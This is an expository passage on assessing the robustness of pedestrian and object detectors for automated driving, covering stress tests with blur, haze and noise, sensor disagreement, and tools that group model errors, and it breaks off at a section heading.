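### Difficulty measured by viewing time

Error consistency is of little use if people hardly ever err, as with clear pictures of a pedestrian or a parked car. Viewing time can still separate easy images from harder ones, which people have to see for longer before recognising what they show. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) uses this measure to calibrate the difficulty of image collections.

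*How hard can it be?* (2017) measured how long online workers took to decide whether each of 11,540 photographs contained a given kind of object. Liu and colleagues used the time workers spent labelling an image as one of their two measures of how hard it was for people. These times also include reading the question, pressing a button and being distracted, so a single slow answer is weak evidence that the image is hard.

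Viewing time, like human error, does not reveal problems that people cannot see. Clutter or a half-hidden object slows people down, but a pattern too faint to see should not. An assessor who used viewing time only to select hard images for testing would miss the failures that people do not expect. It is more useful after a test, when testers could sort the images by how long people needed and look at the model's errors on the quickest ones. Ordinary visual difficulty is unlikely to explain those errors. A mannequin with reflective strips would probably be in that group, since a driver would recognise it at a glance.

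## Stress tests with slight blur, haze and noise

Sorting a detector's errors by how easy the images are for people requires a collection of errors. Developers of self-driving cars find many errors through road tests. When a test car fails at something, engineers retrain the software and send the car out again. If there are very many kinds of rare problems on the road, this cycle may never make the car much safer.

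### Why more test miles are not enough

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, starts with a car that is supposed to have one critical mishap per 100 million miles. Testers have to drive several times that distance to check this. Koopman put the total at a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

Even a billion miles of test driving may reveal very little. Suppose a car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles, and there are 100 equally common kinds. Each kind then occurs about once per 100 million miles, so engineers would see it about ten times in a billion test miles and, with luck, fix all 100 kinds. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurs about once per 100 billion miles. Engineers would then see only about 1% of them in a billion miles, and fixing those would raise the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles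 to about 1.01 million.

If there are N equally common kinds of surprise, the share that never appears in a billion miles is about e^(−1,000/N). Dividing a million miles by that share gives the distance between surprises after engineers have fixed everything they saw. The first and last rows of the table are Koopman's cases, and the middle two follow from the same assumptions.

| Kinds of surprise | Share seen in a billion miles | Miles between surprises after the fixes |
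|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.995% | 22 billion |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.7 million |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1.1 million |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1.01 million |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. On a real road some surprises are much more common than others, so the first fixes help a lot and later ones help less and less. Koopman worries about a "heavy tail", a very large number of rare events that together make up much of the risk. In the abstract of *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he says only that such a tail could defeat a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. The arithmetic also assumes that every fix works, which is optimistic.

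Test tracks and simulators can stage rare events, but Koopman points out that they test only what somebody has thought of, such as reflective clothing. Stress testing relies less on foresight. Testers add slight blur, haze or noise to ordinary footage and check which detections fail.

### Blur and haze on pictures of people

In *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (2018), Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, including Koopman, tested several of the best person detectors of the time on images altered in common ways.

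Some of the changes treat the whole picture alike. Gaussian blur, for example, replaces each pixel value with a weighted average of the values around it. Real haze affects distant objects more than near ones, and the standard formula for it therefore contains distance:

hazy value = t × clear value + (1 − t) × haze value, where t = e^(−β × distance)

The share of light that gets through haze depends on the haze's density and the distance the light travels. If 90% gets through ten metres of haze, 59% gets through 50 metres. A pedestrian whose clothes differ from the road behind by 50 in pixel value would still differ by 45 at ten metres, but only by about 30 at 50 metres. The blur from a badly focused lens also varies with an object's distance.

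To imitate haze and poor focus realistically, the team therefore needed to know how far away everything in a picture was. They used stereo images, pairs taken by two cameras side by side. Near objects shift more between the two pictures than distant ones, so the size of the shift gives the distance.

If a detector's confidence score for a person falls from 0.9 to 0.3, engineers could keep the detection by lowering the threshold to 0.3, but how many false detections this adds differs from one detector to another. To measure the damage to detection, Pezzementi and colleagues therefore set the threshold at the score the person received and counted the average number of false detections per image.

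In *Putting image manipulations in context*, Pezzementi and colleagues found cases, with both ordinary and depth-based changes, in which performance dropped catastrophically although people could barely perceive the change. The most extreme examples come from one detector, MS-CNN, under moderate blur and haze. In these pictures, the rate of false detections needed to keep detecting the person rose by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

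The table shows what such a rise would mean for a detector that processes ten images a second, as SMIRK does, and starts with a hypothetical rate of one false detection per 10,000 images.

| Rise | False detections per image | At ten images a second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | One every 17 minutes |
| 1,000 times | 0.1 | One a second |
| 100,000 times | 10 | 100 a second |

A car can't brake every second for pedestrians who aren't there, so in practice its developers would leave the detection threshold unchanged and the car would miss the person.

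These pictures show the largest changes the team found for MS-CNN, so they don't show how often moderate haze has such an effect. People could probably also see the haze in them. If so, it belongs with the causes that people see and misjudge, since an assessor who recognises everyone in a slightly hazy street has little reason to expect errors. The barely perceptible changes are closer to the faint causes.

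Slight blur can cause such errors without an attacker. It removes fine detail across the whole image, so a detector that depends on that detail may lose many small pieces of evidence at once.

Other detectors have a similar weakness. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) shows Faster R-CNN failing to recognise objects in a picture with added snow, although people could still see the objects clearly. According to its abstract, a range of standard detectors kept only 30% to 60% of their original performance on corrupted images. Training on pictures redrawn in other visual styles helped substantially.

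### Running the same footage twice

Testing a detector normally requires someone to label the footage by drawing a box around every object in every frame, so that software can count what the detector missed. Ansys estimates that this takes about 800 hours of work for each hour of footage. At that rate, labeling 1,000 hours of driving would take 400 people a year.

Hologram, a tool from Koopman's company Edge Case Research, avoids this cost by comparing the detector with itself:

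1. It runs raw footage through the trained detector and stores the detections.
2. It alters every frame slightly, for example by blurring or sharpening it, but not so much that a person would fail to recognise anything.
3. It runs the altered footage through the same detector.
4. It compares the two sets of detections frame by frame and marks the objects whose detection became weak or disappeared.

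Slight blur doesn't change which pedestrians are in the scene, so a system should detect the same ones in the original and blurred footage. Where the results differ, at least one is wrong, and analysts can check those frames first. Someone still has to judge which result is wrong, because a detection that disappears after blurring may have been false to begin with.

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. The tester needs to know only how two outputs should relate, not what the correct output is. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) applies it differently, by pasting an extra object into a picture and checking whether the detector's output for everything else stays the same. The comparison excludes the output for the pasted object, because a clumsy join with the background could affect it.

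Hologram also uses changes in detections over time. If a detection flickers for a few frames and then becomes steady, the detector had difficulty when the object first came into view. An analyst who saw only the later frames would count the detection as a success.

In his 2018 talk, Koopman showed several weaknesses found with the tool. The detector missed a person standing next to a light pole, another in front of a dark vehicle, and a cyclist. It also produced a false detection on a lane marking. A driver would find all of these scenes easy. Ansys describes a stop sign whose detection weakened, disappeared and came back, and the same thing happened in other scenes. Leaves behind the sign, glare or low contrast might cause this. Safety engineers call such a cause a *triggering condition*, a circumstance in the world that exposes a weakness in a system with no broken part.

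The method is appealing because nobody had to suspect light poles in advance. However, the published examples are single pictures without counts, so they do not establish that poles cause misses. To establish that, testers would have to compare the miss rate for people beside poles with the rate for similar people in the open. The claim that the tool finds problems 30 times faster than manual analysis comes from Ansys, which was selling the tool.

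The comparison does not catch two kinds of failure. First, if the detector misses a worker in a yellow vest in both runs, no detection disappears, so Hologram can mark the miss only if the detector found the worker in another frame. Second, the comparison cannot reveal failures that occur only in conditions missing from the footage. A thousand hours of daytime driving will not show how a detector responds to reflective strips in headlamp light, however the software alters the pictures.

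The idea has since spread beyond roads. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) tests a screw detector used by a robot that refurbishes laptops. An evolutionary search, which keeps the most promising image changes and varies them further, produced up to 400 altered versions of each of 827 pictures. Random search produced an equally large set, bringing the total to about 661,600. That is too many for a team to inspect by hand, but software can compare the detections on each altered picture with those on the original.

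### Comparing two detectors or two sensors

Testers can also run a second detector on the same image instead of running the first one again. If only one of them finds a pedestrian, the other is wrong or the pedestrian isn't there, so testers can detect an error without labels here too. This can expose a miss that the first detector makes with or without blur.

It is better to pair different kinds of sensors than similar detectors, because different sensors fail for different physical reasons. In MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types of Sensors*, Danny Atsmon, who ran the simulation company Cognata, explained that lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, cannot sense glass, that radar senses mainly metal, and that pictures can fool a camera. A camera should therefore detect a person printed on the back of a van as a pedestrian, while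 lidar should detect a flat surface.

A car with several sensors produces such disagreements all the time, but its software usually resolves them. In *Perception Metrics (Metrics Episode 9)* (2020), Koopman argues that developers should count them anyway. Suppose each of three sensors misses one object in 1,000. If the misses are independent, all three fail together once in a billion objects, and any given pair fails together once in a million. If a pair actually fails together 100 times per million objects, the misses are not independent and the one-in-a-billion figure does not hold, even if the third sensor detected the object every time.

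Koopman makes the same argument about trackers that keep following an object through frames where the detector misses it. Missing one frame in ten may be harmless if the misses are random, but if they cluster around one type of object or surroundings, the tracker hides a blind spot in the detector.

When both observers miss the same object, comparing them does not reveal the error, so the comparison is less useful the more their errors overlap. Geirhos and colleagues measured an error consistency of 0.711 between two networks. At that level, two models with 95% accuracy each would share about 73% of their errors, and comparing them could reveal only the other 27% of each model's errors. Those networks were classifiers tested on artificial images, and the errors of detectors on street footage may overlap less, but a second detector trained on the same data is still a poor choice for this comparison.

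Camera-based models that share training data can also all make the same mistake. Koopman describes data collected in cool weather in the north-eastern United States, when nobody was wearing shorts. A system trained on it learned, in effect, that brown things sticking out of the ground with green on top are bushes or trees. In summer, a person in shorts and a green shirt may fit that description. Lidar could help if its software had not been trained on data from the same cool-weather streets.

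### Five detectors and one stop sign

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) use disagreement as a measurement. They simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles an hour (48 km/h) and ran five detectors on each image to look for the sign. Two were versions of YOLO and three were versions of DETR, a transformer design. All five were trained on COCO, the same everyday photographs used to train the detectors in the emergency-light study.

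The team averaged the five confidence scores, counting any score below 0.20 as zero, and used the standard deviation as a measure of disagreement. The car passed if the average reached 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance of the sign, and stayed there. They calculated that distance from

stopping distance = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. With a reaction time of one second on dry asphalt, this gives about 26 metres, and the study used 25.55.

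The first set of tests combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction, making 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 used more extreme weather and more obstructions. Many scenarios caused no difficulty. Fog and low sun caused the most difficulty of the weather conditions, and partly hidden signs added to the difficulty. The table shows some of the failures that Vassilev and colleagues singled out.

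| Scenario | Average score at 25.55 metres | Where the average finally reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ambulance partly hiding the sign | About 0 | Below 13.55 metres |
| Rainy night, same obstruction | About 0 | About 12.5 metres |
| Rainy day, same obstruction | 0.05 | 11 to 12 metres |
| Extreme rain, fog and low sun, tree partly hiding the sign | 0.70 | About 8 metres |
| Clear day, sign with altered contrast, texture and colour | 0.40 | Unstable even after that point |

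At this speed the car travels 13.4 metres during the one-second reaction time, so in the first scenario it would begin to brake almost level with the sign.

On the rainy night, the average climbed to 0.68, fell to 0.55 as the car got closer, and only then passed the threshold. Such a drop might make a car that has begun to brake release the brakes. The emergency-light study found the same kind of instability, but there the flashing caused it.

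The rain results are probably too favourable. The team used the stopping distance for dry asphalt in all scenarios, although by their own formula a car needs 50.7 metres to stop on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.25. A car that recognised the sign at 30 metres in heavy rain would pass this test but fail to stop before the sign.

In two cases in the study, the detectors agreed while all of them failed. All five gave scores at or near zero when far from the sign behind the ambulance, so the standard deviation was small. With the altered sign, the average score fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 at a distance of 31.55 metres, and the disagreement shrank as it fell. Five scores of 0 have the same standard deviation as five scores of 0.9. Vassilev and colleagues could tell the two apart because they had placed the sign themselves. Someone searching unlabelled footage for disagreement would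 have missed these frames.

It is unclear how surprising these failures are, since people also have trouble with fog, darkness and half-hidden signs. The team did not test whether people could read the sign in the same images. The failure on the altered sign in clear weather is most likely to surprise a driver, but someone had to think of altering the sign.

### Thirty-two changes for driver assistance

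Testers who use artificial changes also have to decide which ones to apply and how strongly. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) found 38 types in the research literature, from sensor noise and blur to snow, zigzag lines and swapped colours. They tested 32 of these on SegFormer, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road or car, and on a system that keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed.

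Every type of change the researchers tested exposed failures, though of differing severity. How alarming these failures are depends on the strength of the change. They increased each change until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. At the top step, a person can only just make out the road, so a failure there is no surprise. Failures at the first step are much more informative for an assessor, because people would hardly expect them.

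The researchers also relied on human judgement to decide which changes counted as valid. They left out rotations, for example, because a large one turns the road upside down and even a person could not drive by the picture. That is a sensible reason to exclude large rotations, but a camera knocked slightly out of line produces a small one, which people looking at the picture might not notice. The equal steps are also not equally hard for people, a problem that Xu and colleagues tried to solve with their difficulty score. These tests do not show how much change a system should have to tolerate.

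### Does sensitivity to artificial noise predict failures on the road?

Software can blur a picture in ways that no lens does, so a detector may fail a stress test because of blur that never occurs in traffic. Lambertenghi and colleagues accept that many of their changes do not resemble anything natural. A detector could also handle every artificial change well and still fail when it encounters a flashing light.

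How serious this is depends on what the test is for. If engineers use it to choose which frames to inspect, a false lead wastes a few minutes, and the method is worthwhile as long as it finds real weaknesses more often than random inspection would. If a regulator used it to decide which of two cars is safer, the scores would have to correlate with failures on real roads, and there is little evidence that they do.

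Some of the evidence is encouraging. Pezzementi and colleagues found that the effects of simple image changes could, in some cases, predict those of the realistic, depth-based ones. Testers could then do without stereo images, although both kinds of change were simulated. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that retraining the two driving systems on common artificial changes also helped them in new environments and weather, so the artificial and more natural conditions must expose some of the same weaknesses. It does not follow that the more noise-sensitive of two systems will have more accidents.

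Vassilev and colleagues came closest to checking the simulations directly, by driving a real car with a camera. The detectors got worse as the team expected from the simulations, but the team ran few tests and describes the comparison as qualitative. Koopman, in a 2019 abstract reproduced alongside *Perception Metrics (Metrics Episode 9)*, says that Hologram finds missed detections in unlabelled video in practice. He is well placed to know, but Hologram is his own company's tool and he gives no figures.

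One way to meet the objection is to search for failures that are likely as well as damaging. Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, did this for lidar, which sees the street as a cloud of points. In a simple demonstration, they gave each point on a chosen car a 10% chance of vanishing. If n of m points vanish, the probability of that particular pattern is

p = 0.1^n × 0.9^(m−n)

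so each additional missing point makes a pattern nine times less likely. The search looked for the most probable pattern that caused a failure. It removed 15 points from the front of the car at one moment, and the perception system turned the car's estimated heading round by almost 180 degrees. The software then predicted that the car would drive the opposite way.

The team then simulated rain with a physical model, using 123 scenes recorded in clear weather. In the heavier rain, the directed search produced a failure rate of 51.2%, compared with 25.1% for random sampling. A random stress test can therefore miss about half of the failures that a directed search would find. These failures are more credible than those from arbitrary noise, but their credibility depends on how accurate the rain model is.

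The lidar example also shows why a detector's scores are not enough. The system still detected the car, and the harm came later, when other software used the wrong heading to predict its path. A lost detection can also be harmless if a tracker or a second sensor makes up for it. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite earlier research showing that tests on recorded pictures don't adequately reveal failures of the whole system, so they also applied their changes in a driving simulator, where each mistake affects what the camera records next.

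A convincing test of the method would not be hard to design. Testers would first rank the situations in a large body of footage by how easily slight noise upsets the detector. They would then label a random sample, including situations that had seemed stable, and count the detector's actual misses in the original pictures. Suppose the detector missed 10% of pedestrians in the most fragile 6% of the sample and 1.5% in the rest. The fragile situations would contain about 30% of all misses. Searching them first would save a great deal of work, but it would leave the other 70% of misses in situations where the detector had looked stable.

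## Tools that group a model's errors, and the people who must interpret them

Testers who have labelled images can also study the errors a model made on them, without adding blur or haze. Hundreds of separate errors are hard to interpret, so researchers have built tools that sort them into groups, which they call blind-spot discovery or slice discovery. Testers can use these tools without suspecting a cause such as reflective clothing in advance, but a person usually has to recognise the cause once the errors are grouped.

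### From a list of errors to a named blind spot

Most of these tools fit into the same procedure:

1. Testers run the model on labelled images that were not in its training data, because networks often make almost no errors on their training images.
2. Software turns each image into a vector, a list of numbers like the embeddings of chest X-rays. Similar images should get similar vectors.
3. A clustering algorithm looks for groups of similar vectors with many errors.
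4. A person looks at the images in each group and describes what they share.
5. Testers collect new images that fit the description and measure the model's accuracy on them.

In an invented example, a detector looks for pedestrians in 2,000 images, each of which shows one person.

| Images | Number | Found | Missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| All others | 1,900 | 1,840 | 60 | 96.8% |
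| Total | 2,000 | 1,900 | 100 | 95% |

The cluster contains 5% of the images but 40% of the misses, which can't be seen from the overall accuracy of 95%. A reviewer describes the cluster as "people with umbrellas", which fits 80 of its 100 images. Testers then collect 500 new pictures of people with umbrellas. If the detector finds about 300 of these people, the description is probably useful. If it finds 465, or 93%, umbrellas hardly matter, and the clustering algorithm had mostly picked out umbrella pictures in which the detector happened to miss the person.

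Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) warn in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* that a tool that returns only a model's errors can make the model look less accurate than it is. If a model recognises 90% of zebras with people beside them, a tool that returns only the other 10% makes the model's accuracy on such pictures look like zero.

### Finding blind spots that researchers planted

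Nobody has a complete list of a real model's blind spots, so it is hard to tell how many a tool has missed. Plumb and colleagues therefore built SpotCheck, which generates simple pictures of squares, circles, rectangles and text in various sizes, colours and textures. A network learns to detect whether a picture contains a square. To create a blind spot, the software mislabels all training pictures with a certain combination of properties, such as a square and a blue circle. The trained networks classified about 99% of the other pictures correctly, but almost none of those in the blind spots.

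The team planted one to three blind spots in each of 100 networks and tested four discovery methods. One was their own, PlaneSpot, which works as follows:

1. It takes each image's vector from the last internal layer of the network under test.
2. It compresses the vector to two numbers, so that every image becomes a point on a plane.
3. It adds the network's confidence score as a third number and looks for clusters.
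4. It ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors, which puts large, bad clusters first.

Under this scoring, a returned group belongs to a planted blind spot if at least 80% of the group's images come from that blind spot. The method has found the blind spot if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of the blind spot's images. Suppose a blind spot has 200 images, and a method returns two groups of 100 with no images in common, each including 90 from the blind spot. Both groups belong to the blind spot, and together they contain 180 of its 200 images, so the method has found it. Either group alone would contain only 45% of the blind spot's images, which is too few.

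Plumb and colleagues repeated the test with photographs from COCO. The task was to say whether an animal was present, and the planted blind spots were groups such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". They lowered both limits to 50% because the task was harder. The table gives the average share of planted blind spots that each method found.

| Method | Simple pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
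| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

On photographs, even the best method missed about half of the blind spots, although all of them were easy to describe. The methods did worse when a network had several blind spots, often because they merged two into one group. Most also had more trouble with narrowly defined blind spots. A real detector may have many narrow weaknesses, so its developers should not treat a short list of clusters as complete. Blind spots planted by using wrong labels may also differ from those that arise naturally.

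### Fifteen students and sixty groups of images

Grouping a model's errors helps little if people misunderstand the groups. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well 15 computer science students understood such groups. The students all had some training or work experience in machine learning. The model was a ResNet-18 that predicted which objects a COCO photograph contained, and the researchers did not plant any errors.

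They chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each, they took four groups of images from PlaneSpot and four from Domino. Domino gets its vectors from CLIP, a separate model trained to match pictures with text. As a baseline, they made four groups of randomly chosen errors, which imitates a developer looking through unsorted mistakes. That gave 60 groups, and three students saw each one.

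Every student worked through 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them. They saw 20 images from each group, with the model's misses marked in red. They described where they thought the model did worse, selected the images that fitted their description, and rated how hard the group was to describe.

To check a description, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find other images that might fit it, then confirmed up to 40 matches by hand. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical images of the same object. They left out 44 of the 180 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 suitable images for each.

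| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

The only statistically significant difference in correctness was between Domino and the random errors. Both tools differed significantly from the random errors in the number of images that fitted the description, and students found the tools' groups easier to describe. But descriptions that fitted more of the images were not significantly more likely to be correct. Across the two tools, 61% of all descriptions were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images.

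The students often disagreed. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups, such as one they described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different descriptions.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that the tools can help people but also mislead them, and that users should test every description on new images. They suggest that the tools favour misses within a group, as in the zebra example. They also think disagreement could be useful if a team discussed several possible descriptions of the same group.

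The ranking of the tools is less certain than these conclusions. Domino forms its groups with CLIP, and CLIP also selected the images for checking, which may have favoured Domino. In a small trial with five descriptions, the model's accuracy on matching images depended heavily on how the images were found, at 47% with one search method and 30% with another. The overall pattern held under three versions of the check, but all three used CLIP. Plumb and Johnson worked on both studies, but they do not seem to have favoured their own method, PlaneSpot, which came second.

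The students' task was also easy in one respect, because anyone can see pizza under broccoli. A specialist looking at X-rays may know more about the images but still be unable to see what causes the errors.

### When people cannot see what the images share

Plumb and colleagues define a blind spot as a set of images "united by a human-understandable concept" on which a model does significantly worse. This definition excludes a group united by something people cannot see, such as slight smoothing by a camera's software. A clustering algorithm could still find such a group, because it compares vectors and requires no verbal description.

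Whether a tool can group errors by a cause people can't see depends on where its vectors come from. CLIP is trained to match pictures to text, and few captions mention compression or sensor noise, so its vectors may not capture them. The tested model's internal values are more promising, since they contain what the model passes on to its final decision. In the X-ray experiments, for example, a probe could recover patients' race from a network trained only to detect disease. In SpotCheck, methods that used the tested model's own vectors were also less affected by which properties defined a blind spot.

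If a cluster does form, the reviewer may see nothing but 20 ordinary pedestrians and dismiss it as noise. Worse, the reviewer may find a visible property that happens to accompany the real cause. Suppose that in the invented example the detector finds 60% of pedestrians in images from one version of the camera software and 96.8% in all other images. Most cars with that version drove at night, so the reviewer writes "night". Testers collect new night images, 70% of which come from the same software version. The expected accuracy is

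0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 96.8% = 71%

This is 24 points below the overall accuracy of 95%, so the description would pass the 20-point test that Johnson and colleagues used. Engineers might then add night images to the training data, while cars with the faulty version would keep missing pedestrians by day. Testing on new images is therefore a good check on whether a group of errors is real, but a weaker check on whether the group's name gives the cause.

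### Descriptions from language models

Having a language model propose many descriptions can reduce the dependence on a single reviewer. In *LADDER* (2024), a language model reads a selection of sentences and lists attributes that a classifier may depend on. For each attribute, software then gathers images that lack it and checks whether the classifier errs more often on them.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method, developed at Apple for object detectors. A language model first lists conditions that might make the task hard, such as a bicycle lying on the ground, then adds others based on descriptions of the actual images. A second model, which processes both pictures and text, scores how well each object fits each condition, from 0 to 1. The method keeps a condition if the detector errs more often on objects that fit it better. In one test it kept "dumpsters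 that visually resemble trucks". It rejected very distant cars because the errors showed no consistent trend, although many people would have guessed that distant cars were a weakness.

To test GH-ESD, three experienced researchers studied the errors of several detectors and defined 21 groups. Annotators then marked the matching objects. A common score, Precision@10, is the share of correct assignments among the ten images or objects that a method assigns most confidently to a group. GH-ESD scored 0.73, and the best earlier method, HiBug2, scored 0.63. GH-ESD also needed only 102 descriptions, compared with 3,666 for HiBug2. A language model judged 74% of GH-ESD's descriptions relevant to a known group, compared with 36% of HiBug2's.

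The benchmark contains only errors that experts could name, because Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' output with the correct answer for every object outside the defined groups. This made scoring possible but removed any failure whose cause the experts could not see. Most of the success came from conditions that the language model already associated with difficult images. These scored 0.62 on their own, while conditions drawn from the images alone scored 0.21. Language models may therefore help most with causes that someone has already written about.

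A separate language model can also give the wrong reason. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) shows a group of women whom a classifier had labelled as men. One existing tool explained the errors with the word "native" and Domino explained them with "man", but a developer could not tell from either word what to fix.

An alternative is to analyse a model that first predicts a list of named properties and uses only those to choose a label. Testers can change one predicted property and see how the label changes. In one image collection, most land birds appear on land and most waterbirds on water, but the model still labelled about 80% of land birds on water correctly. In one group of errors, it had also wrongly predicted that the birds were medium-sized, a property that went with waterbirds 94% of the time in this collection. A reviewer who saw only a group of misclassified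 land birds on water would probably blame the background.

This method ties the explanation to the model's actual decision, but people must supply the list of properties. If faint noise made the model misjudge a bird's size, the method would report a problem with size. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that it may work less well when the list is incomplete.

### Changing one property with an image generator

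Descriptions of existing images cannot separate two properties that usually occur together, such as night and a certain software version, but an image generator can change one without changing the other. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) edits images of faces, birds and plants in this way and records how each edit changes a classifier's score. One age classifier was 95% accurate overall but only 68% accurate on faces with a fringe, and training it on the edited images raised the second figure to 96%.

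*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, a system that automates the whole cycle of proposing, testing and revising explanations. SAIA uses a language model to propose a property that the tested model may rely on, generate or edit pictures with and without it, and compare the tested model's scores. If the results do not fit the explanation, SAIA revises it and tries again, usually for two to four rounds.

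The researchers tested SAIA on 130 models built to depend on a known property, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores away from beaches. A second language model compared SAIA's explanations with those of three simpler methods. When the dependence was strong, it judged SAIA's explanation closer to the truth in about 60% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. The advantage was clearer for models that required two properties at once, such as a wooden bench on a beach. SAIA identified both properties in 80% of these cases, while a version without the revision step never did. When either property was enough, SAIA found both in only 20% of cases, probably because it stopped after finding the first. A safety team could make the same mistake if it stopped investigating after finding one good explanation.

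SAIA also examined YOLOv8, a detector trained for driving, and found that it gave pedestrians higher scores when there was a crosswalk in the picture. An assessor would want to know this because people also cross elsewhere. People see this kind of cause but misjudge its effect on the detector, since a driver can recognise someone who is not on a crosswalk.

Causes too faint to see are harder for these tools to find. SAIA can test a property only after its language model has put it into words, and Li and colleagues say the model's existing biases may limit what it proposes. SAIA did less well on models built to have unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly to men. Generated pictures also never pass through the car's own lens, sensor and image processor, so they may lack the pattern that causes the error. An edit that removes a crosswalk may also alter faint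 details elsewhere in the picture. Testers could check for this by making an equally large edit to something irrelevant, such as a cloud, and comparing the change in score.

Another kind of generator-based test doesn't start from a description in words, so testers don't need a good guess about what to test. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes StylEx, a method that changes a generator's internal numbers one at a time. Testers can see which numbers affect the classifier before anyone works out what they stand for. But the generator must have learned the relevant pattern, and a person comparing the pictures from before and after a change may still see no difference.

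### Using a group without naming it

Testers can confirm that a cluster is real without naming it. They can take new labelled images, assign them to clusters by their vectors alone, and only then count the errors. In the invented example, about 100 of the next 2,000 images would fall into the suspect cluster. If the detector again found only about 60% of the pedestrians in those images, the weakness would be real, even if everyone who looked at the images disagreed about what the images had in common.

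Some newer methods also judge how well a group holds together without asking people. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, link each image to its nearest neighbours and look for a group with large errors and many internal links. They give each image i a weight w between 0 and 1 and choose the weights that maximise

Σ wᵢ·lᵢ + λ·Σ wᵢ·wⱼ·qᵢⱼ

where l is the model's error on an image, q is 1 if two images are linked and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much the links count. A limit on the sum of the weights keeps the group small. On a standard benchmark with three types of planted weakness, the method's Precision@10 was 47% to 61%, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino. Yu and colleagues still want groups that people can interpret, but they point out that scoring tools against existing labels can overlook failures those labels do not describe. Their vectors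 come from a separate pretrained model, however, so a cause that leaves no trace in those vectors would still be lost.

Retraining can also work from group membership. Zhang and colleagues gave extra weight to training pictures that resembled a known group of missed bicycles. This raised the detector's score for bicycles, which reflects both missed and false detections on a scale from 0 to 100, from 27.2 to 33.6. Ordinary extra training on bicycle pictures raised it only to 28.6. The group had a name, "bicycle partially occluded by a person", but the retraining step needed only a number for each picture. In a separate test on birds, retraining with unnamed groups from Domino gave 89.8% accuracy on the hardest group, close to the 90.4% with GH-ESD. The gap was larger on faces, at 82.7% with Domino and 88.2% with GH-ESD, so the quality of the groups matters.

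A cluster still needs a descriptive name before engineers can send a car out to film more examples or a manufacturer can warn drivers about it. To find out what the images in an unnamed cluster have in common, engineers could compare their camera, software version, exposure time and location with those of the other images, provided someone kept these records. If one software version had produced 10% of all images but 80% of those in the cluster, engineers would have a strong lead even if they saw nothing unusual in the images. The same comparison could reveal that a medical model was relying on which hospital an image came from.

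People can also help without describing a group. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) asked an annotator only to confirm whether selected errors followed the same pattern. For several groups, their best methods reached competitive accuracy using 2% to 10% of the available information about which errors belonged together. But the models classified toxic comments, which an annotator can read. The annotator would have no basis for an answer if two X-rays differed in a way nobody can see.

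Like stress tests on recorded footage, these methods cannot find failures in conditions that nobody filmed. They also depend on the labels. If the annotator and the detector both missed a pedestrian, the records contain no error to group.

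## A safety requirement based on what humans can see

Stress tests and error-grouping tools can show that a model fails in some condition, but not how much fog, blur or noise it should withstand. To set that limit, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) proposed in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that a change to an image should not affect the machine's decisions if it does not affect people's.

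For most software, engineers can specify the correct behaviour in advance, such as how hard and how soon a brake must press, but nobody can fully describe what a pedestrian looks like in every posture, outfit and light. Developers use machine learning because they can't write such a description, and without one, nobody can say exactly when the resulting component is wrong. A label gives the correct answer for one picture, but it does not show whether missing a pedestrian in light fog is a defect or an excusable failure. Earlier robustness tests mostly used image changes that people can hardly see, or set the strength of larger changes arbitrarily.

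Human vision is a reasonable starting point because the studies of error consistency found that models make many errors on images that people find easy.

### Measuring how much change people tolerate

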